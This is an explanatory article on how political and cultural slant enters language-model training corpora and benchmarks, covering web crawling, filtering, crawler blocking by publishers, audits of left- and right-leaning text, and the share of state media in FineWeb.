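# Political and cultural slant in language-model training corpora and the neutrality of benchmarks

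## How corpora and benchmarks are made, and what slant and neutrality mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, the collection of text its developers train it on. Most of that text comes from web pages that people, newsrooms and governments wrote for their own audiences. Many of those pages lean toward one party, country or culture, and a systematic lean of this kind is called slant. Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. People write benchmarks too, often from similar sources, so slant can enter a model through its training text and can also affect the benchmarks used to measure it.

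### From web page to model

Most open corpora start from the free web archive of Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has collected billions of pages since 2008. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, interviewed its staff and reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 used a filtered version of the archive.

Common Crawl holds a partial and unrepresentative sample of the web. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, takes three to five billion addresses per crawl from a database of about 25 billion. It favours domains that many other sites link to, directly or through a chain of links, and takes more pages from them. A large news agency is therefore well represented in the archive before anyone has assessed its reporting, while a local paper whose links circulate only on Facebook, which blocks the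 crawler, may be missing entirely. The crawler also runs from the United States, so a site with several language versions may serve it the English one.

The raw archive is too messy to train on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI cleaned it for an open model family. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites, simple rules removed pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and a language classifier kept only documents containing English. These filters cut the archive from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The team then removed repeated text, a step called deduplication. Exact copies made up 67% of these documents, and after the team also removed near copies and repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained, under 4% of the original number. The team sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades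 of quality, using a quality classifier trained on examples of good text that included Reddit explanations and chatbot conversations. Finally, the team raised the share of science and software pages and repeated the best-graded pages up to seven times.

Several steps in this sequence can shift the political balance of a corpus, though none targets political content. Deduplication is the clearest case. A wire report that 200 sites reprint counts 200 times in the raw archive and perhaps once after deduplication. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a widely used English corpus in which copies were removed only within each crawl, so an article that stays online for years can appear once per crawl. For other languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, removed copies across all crawls. They then repeated certain documents up to ten times, depending on how many copies the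 web had held and how often their filters rejected documents with that many copies. Each of these policies gives a heavily syndicated story a different weight.

Language detection matters too, because it determines which pages represent each language. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

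In pretraining, the next stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, developers trained the model on example dialogues, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. For the largest Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Post-training can still change how a model handles a political question, so the slant of a corpus and the slant of an assistant's answers need to be measured separately.

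### How publishers block crawlers

A publisher that wants to stay out of training corpora can place a file called robots.txt at the root of its site, listing crawlers by name and the pages each should not visit. OpenAI's training crawler is GPTBot and Common Crawl's is CCBot. Site owners can also block Google-Extended, which *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists among AI crawlers, to keep their text out of the training of Google's Gemini models. A site that blocks GPTBot but not CCBot still supplies text to anyone who trains on Common Crawl.

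Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. A block normally affects only later crawls, so pages collected earlier stay in the corpora. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model family from Switzerland, describes an exception. The developers applied sites' January 2025 robots.txt files to every crawl back to 2013 and deleted the blocked text. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps the rule.

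Blocking can change the political balance of a corpus because some kinds of outlets block more often than others. Among 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of the neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning ones and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones. The gap between left and right depends on how outlets are classified. When the researchers instead sorted some 15,200 domains by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter, the rates were 7.3% for strongly left domains, 7.0% for strongly right ones and 18.5% for those with mixed audiences. On both measures, outlets in the middle blocked GPTBot more often than those on the left or right.

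It is less certain whether blocking has already changed the corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of FineWeb tokens from strongly partisan domains rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025, a relative increase of 12%. Elsewhere in the paper, they give increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right around 2023, which are hard to reconcile with the smaller figure. They do not attribute the rise to blocking.

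### The parts of a benchmark

A typical benchmark consists of questions, an answer key, and a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. For example, an author might write the multiple-choice question "Which body confirms judges of the highest court?", offer the Senate, the cabinet, a judicial council and the monarch as options, and mark "the Senate" as correct. That answer is right for the United States but wrong for many other countries. The question doesn't name a country, so the slant comes from the author's assumption that it is about the United States.

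The simplest scoring rule is the share of answers that match the key. Since a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of them right, many developers rescale the result. Penedo and colleagues use

new score = (score − random baseline) / (1 − random baseline),

and set anything below the baseline to zero. A model with 70% correct answers on four-option questions thus gets (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

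Questions of opinion have no answer key, but people can rate the answers instead. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate chatbot answers on divisive issues such as abortion and gun control, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Other benchmarks use a model judge, which is a language model that rates the answers. Both human and model raters can introduce slant into the score.

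Benchmarks also affect what goes into corpora. Penedo and colleagues judged cleaning steps by training pairs of small models that differed only in the step being tested, then comparing their scores on 84 tasks chosen from 197 candidates. They acknowledge that they did not consider the tasks' "cultural alignment", a known weakness of translated tasks. If the tasks favour one country's knowledge, pages containing that knowledge are more likely to pass the filters. Developers also delete training documents that overlap with test questions, so that a model cannot answer from memory. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes one such deletion, which removed 2.3 million documents containing 0.4% of the tokens in the pool.

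### Selection, framing and valence

Researchers classified forms of media bias long before language models existed. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes how D'Alessio and Allen reviewed 59 studies of American presidential elections and distinguished bias in the choice of stories, the amount of coverage each party receives, and the opinions that journalists insert. Newer schemes use different categories. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), for instance, lists selection, depth of coverage and tone as forms of bias and treats framing separately. Three forms cover most cases of bias in training text and model answers.

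Selection is what a text or corpus covers and leaves out, and how much room it gives each subject. A newspaper that reports every strike and no factory openings is slanted in its selection, even if each article is faultless.

Framing concerns the choice of words and storyline. For example, "estate tax" and "death tax" are names for the same tax, and "undocumented" and "illegal" can describe the same migrant.

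Valence is how favourable a text is to a person, party or country. It can differ between texts that share a subject and vocabulary. For example, two profiles of a minister may cover the same reform, with one dwelling on its successes and the other on its cost.

Slant can arise without anyone planning it. *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) notes that media bias takes the same forms whether or not it is intentional.

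### Why filters leave slant in place

Slant differs from falsehood because every sentence in a slanted text can be true. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which presents a tool for tracking news coverage, notes that fact-checking tools therefore have difficulty detecting selection and framing. Slant also differs from toxicity, which means the insults, threats and hatred that developers try to keep out of training text. The Apertus developers trained classifiers on examples of violence, abuse and bias against groups (by race, gender, religion or ability), then dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each of nine languages. This filter would keep a polite article that favours one government.

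In an invented example, soldiers from Estmark cross an unmarked stretch of the border with Norland, and a corpus holds 1,000 reports about it, 900 from Norland's press and 100 from Estmark's. All are accurate, but Norland's papers call the crossing an "incursion" and interview frightened villagers, while Estmark's call it a "patrol" and interview the soldiers' families. A perfect accuracy filter removes no reports, so Norland's share stays at 90%. A toxicity filter that removes 5% of each side's reports leaves 855 and 95, and the share is still 90%. Deduplication can raise or lower the share. If 300 of Norland's reports are copies of one agency story, 601 remain against Estmark's 100, and Norland's share falls to 86%. If 60 of Estmark's are copies instead, 41 remain against Norland's 900, and Norland's share rises to 96%.

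During pretraining, the model then lowers its loss by reproducing the imbalance. Suppose every report contains a sentence that ends in one of the two words, and nothing before that word reveals which country's paper the report comes from. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "incursion" 0.9 and "patrol" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33, the lowest any split can achieve. If the context does reveal the source, for example because the two presses write in different languages, the best prediction depends on the source, and the same model can write "incursion" in one language and "patrol" in the other.

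A developer could include each Estmark report nine times, making the counts equal at 900 each. Whether that would make the corpus more neutral depends on what "neutral" means.

### Three senses of neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. In their view, the moderate views between left and right are also a political position, and saying nothing favours the stronger side. They take the idea that neutrality comes in degrees from the philosopher Joseph Raz. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a related argument by John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. He held that all three could not be achieved together, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. Deduplication illustrates the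 difference between aim and effect, because it has no political aim but still changed Norland's share.

Even a matter of degree needs a scale, and disputes over slanted models involve at least three.

**Balance between positions** means treating opposing sides comparably. In Stray and colleagues' precise version, an answer is first discarded if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the most nearly equal approval from both sides. Suppose three answers have approval of 0.80 and 0.40, 0.65 and 0.63, and 0.50 and 0.50. The rule selects the second answer and discards the third, which is perfectly even but less popular with both sides than the second.

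**Agreement with the evidence** asks that an answer state what the evidence supports, whichever side that pleases.

**Equal relevance** means that a test or an answer serves people of different cultures equally well. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers on the subject. One found that 28% of the questions in a standard English examination benchmark were culturally sensitive, meaning they require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Bhandari adds that calling a system biased is always a value judgement, which researchers should spell out.

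An answer can satisfy one of these demands and violate another. If a chatbot is asked whether the climate is changing and gives one paragraph to each side, its answer is balanced but misleads about the evidence. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their definition to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon.

If all 100 answers in a law quiz are correct, the quiz agrees with the evidence. But if 80 of the questions concern American law, it is far less relevant to a lawyer in Nairobi than to one in Chicago.

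A civics test that takes ten questions from the schoolbooks of each of ten countries gives every country the same weight. But if the governments approve the schoolbooks, the opposition's account of events may be missing from all ten answer keys, which would make the test unbalanced.

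## Left-leaning and right-leaning text in open English corpora

One group of researchers checked six open datasets for political balance by labeling their documents as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning and comparing the totals. Four are pretraining corpora. Dolma is the Allen Institute's main corpus for its OLMo 2 models, and Dolmino is a smaller, more selective mix on which those models finish their pretraining. RefinedWeb is a filtered version of Common Crawl, made for the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi. The Pile, from 2020, combines web pages with books, scientific papers and other hand-picked sources. The other two datasets come from OLMo 2's post-training and contain example dialogues and pairs of better and worse answers.

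### Counting documents

The auditors sampled documents from each dataset and used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to label each one. Their results for the OLMo 2 data follow.

| Dataset | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 299,915 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | 200,000 | 5.3% | 1.7% | 3.1 |
| Example dialogues | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.8 |
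| Answer pairs | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 6.3 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by a factor of 2.3 to 12. The pretraining corpora contained a larger share of political text than the post-training data.

About 94% of Dolma is labeled neutral, and most of that text has nothing to do with politics. When the auditors sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. Another 658 documents dealt with government and elections, so a document labeled neutral can also be political but have no clear lean.

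Left-leaning and right-leaning documents mostly cover the same topics. In Dolma 3, the successor to Dolma, 16 of the 20 most common topics in left-leaning documents were also among the 20 most common in right-leaning ones. Topics found only on the left-leaning list included gender, gay rights and affordable housing, while those found only on the right-leaning list included Christianity, business and tax votes in the Senate. The auditors found that the two groups of documents used different arguments and emphases on shared topics, so much of the difference between them lies in framing.

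### What the classifier's errors can explain

The count depends on the accuracy of the labels. The auditors tested them on news articles that two annotators with postgraduate degrees had rated from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), with a third person settling disagreements. Llama labeled 14.1% of the neutral articles left and 5.5% right, a ratio of about 2.6, which is close to the 2.8 in Dolma. Labeling errors alone could therefore produce a similar ratio in a corpus with no slanted documents.

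However, Llama must have made errors much less often on ordinary web pages, though nobody has measured the rate. If it had mislabelled 14.1% of Dolma's neutral documents as left, it would have labelled at least 13% of Dolma left, but it labelled only 4.3% left. News articles are more often politically borderline than ordinary web pages, such as a page about Python lists.

The conclusion depends heavily on that unknown rate. If errors were a fifth as common in Dolma as in the news articles, they would account for about 2.8 of the 4.3 percentage points labelled left and 1.1 of the 1.5 labelled right. The genuine documents would still lean left, by about three to one. If errors were slightly more than a quarter as common, they would account for nearly all the documents labelled left or right, leaving almost none from which to calculate a balance. The ratios of 6.3 and 11.8 in the post-training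 data are harder to attribute to errors, because the errors there would have to lean left far more strongly than they did on news.

Every dataset still leaned left in a revised version of the audit, which replaced Llama with two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, and added the corpora of OLMo 3. A document now counted as left or right if either model labeled it that way, and Gemma's label was used when one model's label was left and the other's was right.

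The newer models make different errors. Qwen recognised 51% of the left-leaning news articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, and Gemma recognised 50% and 68%. Both miss a larger share of the left-leaning articles, which would make a left majority look smaller than it is. Their false positives are more evenly split between left and right than those of the older models. The published accuracy figures imply that Qwen wrongly labelled about 93 articles as left-leaning and 105 as right-leaning, and Gemma about 90 and 63.

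Some of the remaining errors may come from the instructions to these models, which list "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as left-leaning terms and "death tax" and "pro-life" as right-leaning ones. But "estate tax" is the tax's name in American law, so the models could label an accountant's page left-leaning just for using it.

The auditors also measured slant by source, without labelling individual documents. They took 94 news outlets, 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning by the annotators' ratings of their articles, and counted the documents from each side's websites. They weighted the counts to correct for the larger number of left-leaning outlets. After weighting, left-leaning outlets supplied 65.3% of these documents in Dolmino, 62% in RefinedWeb and 59.3% in Dolma. That is between 1.5 and 1.9 left documents for each right one, a smaller imbalance than in Llama's labels.

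The revised version reports unweighted left-leaning shares of 85.9% for RefinedWeb, 84.6% for Dolma 3 and 79.9% for Dolmino 3. These are weaker evidence than they appear, because 79% of the listed outlets are left-leaning, so the left's share would be 79% if every outlet supplied the same number of documents. Weighting by the number of outlets on each side lowers the shares to about 62%, 60% and 52%, which leaves Dolmino 3 almost even. The revised check is also less independent than the original because it counts only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

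The weighted share shows whether a typical left-leaning outlet supplies more text than a typical right-leaning one. If left-leaning outlets really are more numerous on the web, the unweighted share is closer to the mix of text a model is trained on. The outlets make up a small part of each corpus, and the check provides little information about political text on blogs, forums or campaign sites.

### Similar stances after different filtering

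A left or right label hides what a document supports. The auditors therefore also classified documents by their stance on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state, environmental protection and free markets. For each issue they calculated a stance score,

stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. The score runs from −1, if every document with a position opposes the policy, to 1, if every such document supports it. In the revised counts for Dolma, 4,219 documents supported a liberal society, meaning civil rights, gender equality and protection for minorities, and 1,137 opposed it. The score is (4,219 − 1,137) / (4,219 + 1,137) = 0.58. For free-market policies it is −0.52, for restrictive migration −0.17, and for law and order −0.15.

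The auditors compared pairs of corpora by calculating the Pearson correlation between their eight scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two corpora's scores rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. In the original version, Dolma correlated at 0.99 with both RefinedWeb and The Pile. In the revised version, correlations between pretraining corpora averaged 0.96, and the lowest was 0.93, between The Pile and Dolmino 3. The auditors conclude that filtering and curation do not distort the main political properties of web text.

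This supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to, because a correlation compares the pattern across issues and ignores how strong the lean is. Calculated from the revised counts, the correlation between Dolma and OLMo 2's example dialogues is also 0.93, although their scores for a liberal society are 0.58 and 0.94. Two developers could apply different filters and produce corpora that slant much more or less strongly, yet still get a correlation close to 1.

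Curation can also change how much political text a corpus contains. Slanted documents from the 94 news outlets made up about 1.3% of Dolma 3 but only 0.12% of Dolmino 3, the more selective mix. The unweighted left share fell much less, from 84.6% to 79.9%.

### Whose writing passes a quality filter

Even a filter with no political criterion can favour some writers over others. The people who pick the examples of good text for a trained quality classifier set the standard it applies.

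In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 (2020). The filter's examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. When the researchers applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers, those from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The filter's scores for news sources did not correlate with their factual reliability.

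This is one possible explanation for a left lean in filtered corpora. Americans in cities and those with more education tend to vote Democratic, so a filter that keeps more of their writing might also keep more left-leaning text. Gururangan and colleagues did not test that link, and the corpus audit gives some reason to doubt that it is strong. RefinedWeb's developers avoided trained quality classifiers because of the bias they might introduce, while most of the web text in OLMo 2's corpus had passed through one. Yet RefinedWeb had a slightly higher left share than Dolma in the outlet check, at 62% against 59.3%. If quality filters were the main source of the lean, Dolma should have had the higher share.

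### Do models share the stances of their corpora?

The auditors then tested whether models' answers match the positions that dominate their training text. They used 239 statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters to parties) in seven European countries. One statement was "Childcare being free for all parents for at least three days a week". Because a model's answer can change with the wording, the auditors wrote each statement in six ways and combined each wording with 12 instructions. They collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement.

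For each statement j, the model's score r<sub>j</sub> is the number of times it agreed minus the number of times it disagreed, divided by their sum. The model's stance on a policy issue is then

stance = Σ |r<sub>j</sub>| a<sub>j</sub> r<sub>j</sub> / Σ |r<sub>j</sub>|,

where a<sub>j</sub> is 1 if agreeing means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The weight |r<sub>j</sub>| gives consistent answers more influence. Suppose two statements both favour a policy, and a model scores 0.9 on one and −0.1 on the other. The plain average is 0.4, but the weighted stance is (0.81 − 0.01) / 1.0 = 0.8.

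After post-training, the OLMo 2 models' output favoured the welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. It opposed free-market policies and restrictive migration, and showed no clear position on law and order. Across the pairs of models and datasets, the average correlation between the stances in the models' output and those in the documents was 0.87.

That correlation of 0.87 is based on only eight policy issues. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect. One issue can also change sign when the measurement changes. In the original version, the pretraining corpora opposed an open foreign policy while the models supported it. The auditors suggested that this was because the statements mostly concern the European Union, while the documents discuss the Middle East, Russia and American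 trade. In the revised counts, Dolma supports an open foreign policy by 859 documents to 534.

The original scores also relied on rough labels. Llama's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 65% on 200 hand-labelled documents, ranging from 53% for law and order to 83% for migration.

The auditors say that correlation does not establish cause, but they think pretraining plays the main role. They point out that Dolma's correlation with the pretrained OLMo 2 model (0.88) was only a little lower than the correlation between the answer pairs and the model trained on them (0.93). These figures can't separate the effects of the two stages, because the datasets are so similar that each would correlate with either model. A better argument is that models already lean the same way, though weakly, before post-training, so post-training data can't have caused that earlier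 lean.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh et al., 2025) compared models and corpora on narrower questions. The researchers used 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, for which political scientists had surveyed at least 1,500 Americans per case. Each question offered two positions, one of them the Court's. The researchers asked each of eight models every question 30 times and recorded how often it sided with the Court.

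To find the corresponding views in five corpora, the researchers searched for documents containing keywords such as "lethal injection" or the names of the parties. Llama 3 then rated each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5, and they averaged the ratings for each case. Human ratings of a sample agreed reasonably well with Llama's (rank correlation 0.68). Some averages are based on few documents, as the number of Dolma documents per case ranged from 57 to 2,005.

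The answers of the two OLMo models in the study, both trained on Dolma, correlated with the corpus scores at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than the audit's 0.87, but they rest on 32 data points instead of eight. A correlation of 0.63 means the corpus scores account for about 40% of the variation in a model's answers. Both models were significantly closer to Dolma than to the Democrats, the Republicans or the American public as a whole in the survey.

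The results for other models are less clear. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an open corpus used as a stand-in for its unpublished training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents. The difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with the corpora. GPT-4o correlated significantly with Dolma, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. A model can therefore resemble a corpus without having learned its positions from that corpus, perhaps because both draw on the same web text.

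Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data, but one dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only ten, so the test could easily have missed an effect. They also found that The Pile and C4, Google's filtered version of a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, were less similar to the other three corpora, and suggested curation as a possible reason. This seems at odds with the audit's high correlations for The Pile. Differences on specific legal questions may not show up on broad issues, although small document counts could also produce such differences by chance.

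*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines C4 on 15 politically sensitive topics. The study used a language model to label documents under different personas, so that the labels did not all reflect a single viewpoint. It found strong progressive leanings on social and cultural topics, such as gender equality, gay rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. The corpus audit also points to a left lean on social questions, but it found clear opposition to free-market policies in every corpus it examined, so the evidence on economics is mixed.

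The C4 researchers also trained models further on text from the corpus and took the results as evidence that the corpus's bias can carry over into the models' answers. This kind of experiment is more direct evidence of causation than a correlation, because the researchers change the training text. But further training on chosen documents concentrates their influence, whereas pretraining mixes them with billions of others.

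### The claim that the open web skews conservative

A February 2026 report appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its press release, PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), describes the web text available for training as skewed toward conservative and less accurate material. PSG Consulting, the firm of the American campaign strategist Page Gardner, commissioned the report and published it with Innovating for the Public Good, which Gardner also founded. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm in Washington, did the research. The report is the work of political consultants and ends with recommendations for legislators and regulators.

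The researchers checked whether 153 American news and political sites allowed each of 27 AI crawlers, and compared the sites by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for political leaning and factual accuracy. Centre-left sites were less than 40% accessible, and far-right sites nearly 80%. Sites with a "very low" factual rating were about 90% accessible, and those with a high rating less than 50%. Of the seven crawlers the researchers considered most important, the median centre-left site blocked all seven and the median conservative site blocked none.

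Larger studies support the finding on accuracy. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

The political finding is less certain. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's much larger samples, centrist outlets blocked crawlers most often, and the gap between left and right depended on how outlets were classified. Among the largest publishers, blocking does not divide neatly by political leaning either. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* lists the BBC and the New York Times among the sites that blocked every crawler in its analysis, but also the Daily Mail, the Telegraph and the New York Post. Fox News and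 GB News allowed all of them, as did the Independent and Politico.

PSG Consulting's researchers measured which sites block crawlers and did not examine the contents of any corpus. Jessica González, who co-leads the media-reform group Free Press, writes in Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* that the report shows models to be "disproportionately trained on biased, low-fact and right-leaning sources", but the published findings do not establish that.

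If left-leaning outlets block crawlers more than right-leaning ones do, a corpus shifts to the right, but most of its articles can still come from the left. Suppose left-leaning outlets publish 3,000 articles and right-leaning ones 1,000, giving the left a 75% share. If crawlers can reach 40% of the left's articles and 80% of the right's, they collect 1,200 and 800, and the left's share falls to 60%. If both sides published the same number of articles, the left's share would be only a third at the same blocking rates. Accessibility rates alone are not enough to tell which case is closer to reality, because the result also depends on how much each outlet publishes and how many of its pages a developer keeps.

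C4, The Pile and RefinedWeb were finished before OpenAI introduced GPTBot in August 2023, so blocking it could only have affected newer corpora. Publishers can also sell their text. PSG Consulting counts about a dozen major public licensing agreements, covering more than 50 publications across the political spectrum, and notes that licensing is the main remaining route into training data for sites that block crawlers. Open corpora can't be used to study this licensed text, because it goes to companies that rarely publish what they train on.

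*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) tracks which of 8,082 news domains blocked the crawlers that chatbots use to look up pages while answering, as opposed to training crawlers, from 2022 to 2025. Large, reliable and centrist-to-left outlets did most of the blocking, so the pool of sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, moved to the right. But the sites to which chatbots sent readers in 2025 still leaned slightly left on average. On a scale from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), the average was −0.41 for Perplexity, −0.72 for Anthropic's Claude and −0.43 for ordinary search engines.

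## State media in web crawls, and attempts to filter it out

Governments publish news, most of it free to read and available in many languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of it reaches training corpora. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, holds 118 million articles in 114 languages from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, funds or runs.

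### Matching web addresses

The researchers took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a project that assigns each outlet one of seven levels based on its funding, ownership and editorial control. They grouped the three least independent levels together as controlled outlets. State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) defines these levels as outlets fully subordinate to the authorities, publicly owned or managed outlets whose content the authorities shape, and private outlets whose dependence on government contracts or advertising compromises their coverage. The group includes China's Xinhua, Russia's RT and Qatar's Al Jazeera. Outlets in the other four levels, such as the BBC, count as independent.

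The researchers used a language model to propose a web address for each newspaper, channel and agency on the list, and checked the addresses by hand. They searched for pages from the resulting 1,183 addresses in FineWeb, which covers English crawls from 2013 to 2025, and FineWeb2, which covers other languages up to 2024. This method finds what state outlets publish on their own sites but misses government-scripted news that other newspapers print, which researchers have to find by matching the text.

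The total of 118 million includes repeated copies of the same article, and only 58 million addresses are distinct. Nearly all the repetition is in English, where 79 million copies come from 21 million addresses, almost four copies each. In other languages, 39 million copies come from 37 million addresses. English probably has more repetition because only FineWeb2's developers removed copies across all crawls.

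### Controlled and independent outlets in English

State media supplies very little of the English text in FineWeb. Its share of all pages was 0.36% in 2013, reached about 0.6% in early 2017 and fell to 0.19% by mid-2025. The share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages changed much less, from about 0.14% to about 0.18%.

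| Crawl | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all pages | Independent outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets supplied about one English page in 700 in 2013 and one in 560 in 2025, while independent outlets fell from one page in 450 to about one in 9,000. Controlled outlets' share of the two groups' combined pages therefore rose from 39% to 93%, mostly because independent pages became much rarer. Li and colleagues say that a share of news pages would be more informative than a share of all pages, but they did not calculate one.

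The change came in two abrupt shifts. In autumn 2016, the controlled share of state media pages jumped from 36% to 60% between two consecutive crawls, as the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent pages held steady. Governments are unlikely to have doubled their output in about a month, so the jump may reflect a change in which pages Common Crawl fetched. Li and colleagues do not examine this possibility for 2016, but they warn that page counts depend on crawl policy as well as on what outlets publish.

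Li and colleagues attribute the second shift to a different cause, independent publishers blocking crawlers, because the number of independent pages fell sharply while the number of controlled pages changed far less. They date the shift to late 2024, but their figures for individual crawls show it began earlier. The controlled share rose from 70% in December 2023 to 81% in the next crawl, and from 85% to 91% between February and March 2025.

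Data on blocking fit this timing. *Is Misinformation More Open?* reports that the share of reputable news sites blocking Common Crawl's CCBot rose from 4.8% in September 2023 to 32.8% in January 2024 and 48.3% in May 2025. Only 3.1% of misinformation sites blocked it in May 2025. These samples cover news sites in general, so they support the explanation but don't show which public broadcasters blocked the crawler.

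### Applying 2025 labels to older pages

Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year, so the trend comes entirely from page counts and not from outlets changing category. But the ratings can be wrong for older pages.

The largest case is the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) lists the agency as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as state-controlled from 2025, after the Trump administration ordered it cut to the minimum required by law. State Media Monitor also cites reports that government-appointed managers intervened in Voice of America's editorial decisions.

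Under the new rating, a 2014 Voice of America report counts as controlled. The agency's outlets account for about 9.2 million English pages in the dataset, more than the 8.3 million from all Russian state outlets. The controlled share still rose from 33% to 82% when Li and colleagues used the 2022 ratings, so the trend does not depend on this relabelling.

Li and colleagues also give Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia the agency's rating, although the agency only funds these networks and does not run them. State Media Monitor notes that they are separate corporations and need their own assessments.

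### Why small languages differ

In some languages, state media makes up a far larger share of the available text. The table shows some of Li and colleagues' figures.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
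| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur share is the highest because there is so little other Uyghur text. It represents only about 30,000 pages, compared with roughly 7 million for Russian. FineWeb2 also has about 692 million other Russian pages, including blogs, forums and private news sites where people discuss the same events, but only about 136,000 other Uyghur pages. Since Bible and Wikipedia sites supply much of the text in many small languages, state outlets could account for a large part of the everyday news in those languages. When developers repeat text in scarce languages to make up for the shortage, they also train the model repeatedly on the slant in that text.

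A high share of state media pages in a language does not by itself mean government control. Independent public broadcasters supply all such pages in Māori and Norwegian Nynorsk, and unrated outlets supply about 40% of them in Uyghur and Belarusian.

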